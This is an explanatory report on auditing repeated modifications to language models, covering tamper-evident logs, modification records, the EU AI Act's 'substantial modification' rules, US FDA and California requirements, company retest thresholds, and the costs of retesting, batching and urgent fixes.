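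The trials did not test the easiest way to cheat, in which a developer who controls the log changes record 300 and then recomputes all the later codes. This takes a fraction of a second and leaves no mismatch. Deleting the last ten records leaves none either. Only someone who already has one of the original later codes can detect the change, so the developer should send the newest code to an outside party after every update. Li and colleagues' design allows for this, since their auditor issues signed certificates that contain the current code. They also acknowledge that auditors cannot use the log to detect that a developer trained a model elsewhere and invented its whole history.

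Another, smaller gap is that the formula omits the record's separate identification field, which can name the customer who requested the update. A developer who needs to prove who requested an update should repeat that name in the description.

A complete, unaltered log does not show that an update worked. Li and colleagues removed a tenth of the ratings from the trained model, and the log passed its check. They then tried to recognize the removed ratings by their unusually low loss. Their score was the share of removed ratings correctly recognized minus the share of unseen ratings wrongly recognized. It was 24 percentage points before the removal and 16 after it, compared with 6 for a model retrained without those ratings, so the removal was incomplete.

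### Version control, signatures and component lists

Developers already have tools for parts of a modification record. Version-control systems store each version of a file with its date, its author and a link to the previous version. Hugging Face, a large public library of models, does this, and its model pages can also name a model's base and state whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. These entries form a family tree of public models, but uploaders supply the information themselves. *Audit Before You Merge* found adapters whose real base was a different version of the model from the one listed.

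A digital signature on a model file shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. This lets an auditor confirm that the tested model is the one in service. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, support AI models.

However, a list of components does not record the order in which modifications were made. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied editing, unlearning and pruning to models in six different orders, and the list would be identical for all of them, although the order affected how many edits survived.

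### What a modification record needs

The table shows what the pharmacy could record for its refusal fix (the change from f3 to f4) and why an auditor would want each entry.

| Field | Entry for the refusal fix | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Parent version | Hash and location of f3 | Which model was the starting point, and which one should f4 be compared with? |
| Order | After the adapter, before compression | Which later changes could have weakened the fix? |
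| Method and settings | Fine-tuning, with learning rate, number of steps, prompt format, software version and random seed | Can someone repeat this step with another change left out? |
| Data | Hash and source of the training examples | Did the training bring back anything that had to be removed? |
| Declared scope | Requests for children's doses, fixed before training | Which changed answers were intended? |
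| Tests and results | All test questions, the pass mark, and the results for f3, f4 and every later version | Did the fix work, and does it still work? |
| Approver | Name, date and any objections | Who accepted the known problems? |
| Means of reversal | A saved copy of f3, and the steps for rebuilding later versions without the fix | Can the pharmacy withdraw the fix, and what else would it lose? |

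Records of the settings should be more detailed than developers might expect, and should include the software version, the learning rate and the running averages that editors such as UltraEdit keep. Details of this kind led to ROME's coding error and to the long task vector that spoiled a merge.

The test questions matter as much as the scores, because an auditor who has only "Passed, 97%" can't rerun the test to see whether the fix still holds after compression. A record of objections, such as the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, would help the next auditor decide where to look.

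Saving every version requires fairly little storage. Twenty copies of a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

Removals are harder to document because the record should not preserve the data the developer promised to delete. Storing only a hash of the data doesn't always protect it. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone with the hash can try them all. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this if the developer stores the key separately. But test questions can't be recovered from any hash, so the developer has to write and keep a test that would detect the removed material without repeating it, or accept that nobody can rerun the original check.

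### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026) analyses this term in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If a different company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

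Under Article 43 of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in service are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not fit fact edits that a developer makes by hand. A company planning monthly batches of edits could still rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. Schnurr notes that providers therefore have to decide at the outset how broadly to describe future changes.

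None of this binds providers yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The definition applies to one change at a time, so a long series of small updates might never trigger an assessment. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns of the extra work for providers. The Act contains no method for adding up changes.

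Even a new assessment does not have to repeat every test. The Act's concept comes from general EU product law, and the Commission's guide to that law says providers need not retest aspects the modification does not affect. This works for a machine with separate parts, but the developer of a language model often has to run the test to find out whether an aspect was affected. A developer who retested only the edited facts would have missed the return of hazardous knowledge that Kolbeinsson and colleagues observed.

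A change to one system can also make another system worse. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates the score, as planned in its documentation, and the score becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may still get worse because the second system was validated with the old scores. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

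### Modified general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including the language models behind most chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026. It has published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. They are not legally binding, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

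Computing power is the main criterion for deciding whether a modification creates a new model. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), it does if it uses a third of the computing power that went into training the original. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the company that made the modification then has duties only for that modification, such as adding its new data sources to the original documentation.

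Targeted modifications will almost never reach this threshold. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more. That equals 500,000 fine-tuning runs of 10 million tokens each. A few hundred fact edits take even less computing power than one such run, though they can noticeably change what the model writes about.

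The threshold works for deciding who has to document a model, but it doesn't help an auditor decide when to test one again. General-purpose systems also lack a conformity assessment, as Schnurr points out, so auditors have no official baseline to compare them with.

Schnurr also finds no direct duty in the Act for a company that modifies a system to inform the original provider. If the pharmacy's supplier trains an adapter on f0, the supplier may never learn that the pharmacy has since removed a handbook and compressed the model. The two companies would have to agree by contract to exchange their modification records.

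### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan". Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, finalized in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their impact.

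The impact assessment comes closer than the European rules to addressing accumulated modifications. It should compare the device containing each change to the device without any changes, discuss how one change affects another, and describe the effect of all the changes together. The guidance covers only medical devices. The maker of a language model would also have to know the future changes well enough to predict how they would interact, which is often impossible without building the combined model.

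Usama and Qadir note that the European exception and the FDA's plans both depend on evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer had declared it would. They knew of no earlier method that could provide this evidence for language models. Ordinary training usually failed their own test, so even with a well-written plan, it is still necessary to measure what each update did.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer can therefore set its own threshold, though outsiders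 can read it and check whether the developer keeps to it.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the total computing power used for a model's original training and all later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Like the European threshold, it does not measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks state when a model needs new tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons. The table compares three published versions. "Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

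| Framework | When to test again | Are small changes added up? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Yes, by calendar time |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Yes, by calendar time |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For new frontier models, significant changes in how a model is deployed, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability | No fixed rule |

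Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so an auditor has to use the version in force when a model was released. The older versions are still useful because they handle accumulated changes with a simple time limit. Applying it doesn't require measuring how much each update changed the model, and a developer cannot avoid it by splitting a large update into small ones.

All three frameworks are meant to detect new dangerous abilities. They would not require a test if compression erased a hundred corrected facts, because the model would not have become more capable. For ordinary behaviour, Anthropic's plan to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt is stricter than any of these thresholds, because it covers changes of any size.

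### Rerunning the old tests

The most direct precaution is to keep the test for every modification and rerun all the tests after each new modification. The total number of test runs grows with the square of the number of modifications. Twenty modifications need 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 runs, including 20 for the twentieth. If each test takes an hour, those 20 runs take 20 hours on one machine, or one hour on 20 machines.

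The developer can save time by sampling. If a model has received 10,000 fact edits and 59 randomly chosen ones all still hold, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the edits have been lost. This may be enough for product names, but the developer should test drug warnings every time, because even one lost warning could hurt someone.

Rerunning many tests also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one after each update. Developers who see alarms after most updates will learn to ignore them. A second test with new questions can confirm a failure before anyone delays a release.

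The old tests only cover behaviour that someone once changed on purpose. To find other damage, the developer needs fresh inputs and has to compare each new model with both its predecessor and the original. Over 20 updates, this takes 39 comparisons instead of 20, since the predecessor and the original are the same model the first time. A company that trains its models on user traffic also has to keep the audit inputs out of the training data.

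### Batching and rebuilding

Batching changes reduces the number of test rounds but delays each correction. If requests arrive evenly and the developer processes them once a month, a request waits two weeks on average. A failed batch also takes more work to diagnose than a single failed change.

Developers can start again from the original weights for the other kinds of modification, as they can for fact edits. A periodic rebuild removes the effects of repeated rounding and the remains of old fixes. It also stops the leakage limits from adding up, because the rebuilt model is a single update of the original. A rebuild needs the original weights, all the data and settings, and a full set of tests.

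Rebuilding from a clean base does not remove data that the base was trained on. Removing that data requires retraining the base, and Thudi and colleagues say that retraining a whole network for every removal request takes too much computation to be practical. They describe SISA, which requires less computation. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each, and combines the networks' answers. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the network that used it.

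With ten equal parts, one removal takes about a tenth of the compute of full retraining. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. Ten random requests affect 6.5 of the ten parts on average, so a batch of ten takes about 65% of the compute of full retraining. That is still less than handling them one by one, which would take as much compute as one full retraining. For a language model, however, the service would have to run ten networks for every answer.

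### Urgent fixes

Full testing after every change can delay a fix that users need immediately. Suppose a fault harms ten users an hour and the tests take 20 hours. Waiting for the results would let the fault harm 200 people. Suppose instead that the developer releases the fix immediately and then runs the same tests. If the fix has a 5% chance of causing a new fault that harms 100 users an hour, that fault would last at most 20 hours. The expected harm is then at most 0.05 × 100 × 20 = 100 people, so it is better to release the fix before testing it.

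If the developer skips the tests and a new fault goes unnoticed for 30 days, the expected number of people harmed rises to 3,600. An urgent fix is therefore a good reason to postpone the tests but not to cancel them.

Developers can also reduce the risk by choosing a fix that is easy to undo, such as OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's system prompt. A developer can add a filter or an instruction within hours, test it on the fault and on a short list of the most important behaviours, and then correct the weights in the next regular batch.

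Temporary fixes can stay in place too long, as when an Anthropic patch hid a second bug for months. The record of an emergency fix should therefore include an expiry date, the name of the person responsible for the postponed tests, and the tests to run when someone removes the fix.

Schnurr warns that if regulators treat every small update as a substantial modification, providers may stop improving their systems to avoid another assessment. EU product guidance already allows companies to treat software updates and repairs that do not affect compliance as maintenance. A developer can rarely know in advance whether a change to a model's weights will affect compliance, so an exemption for urgent repairs would need a deadline for completing the skipped tests.
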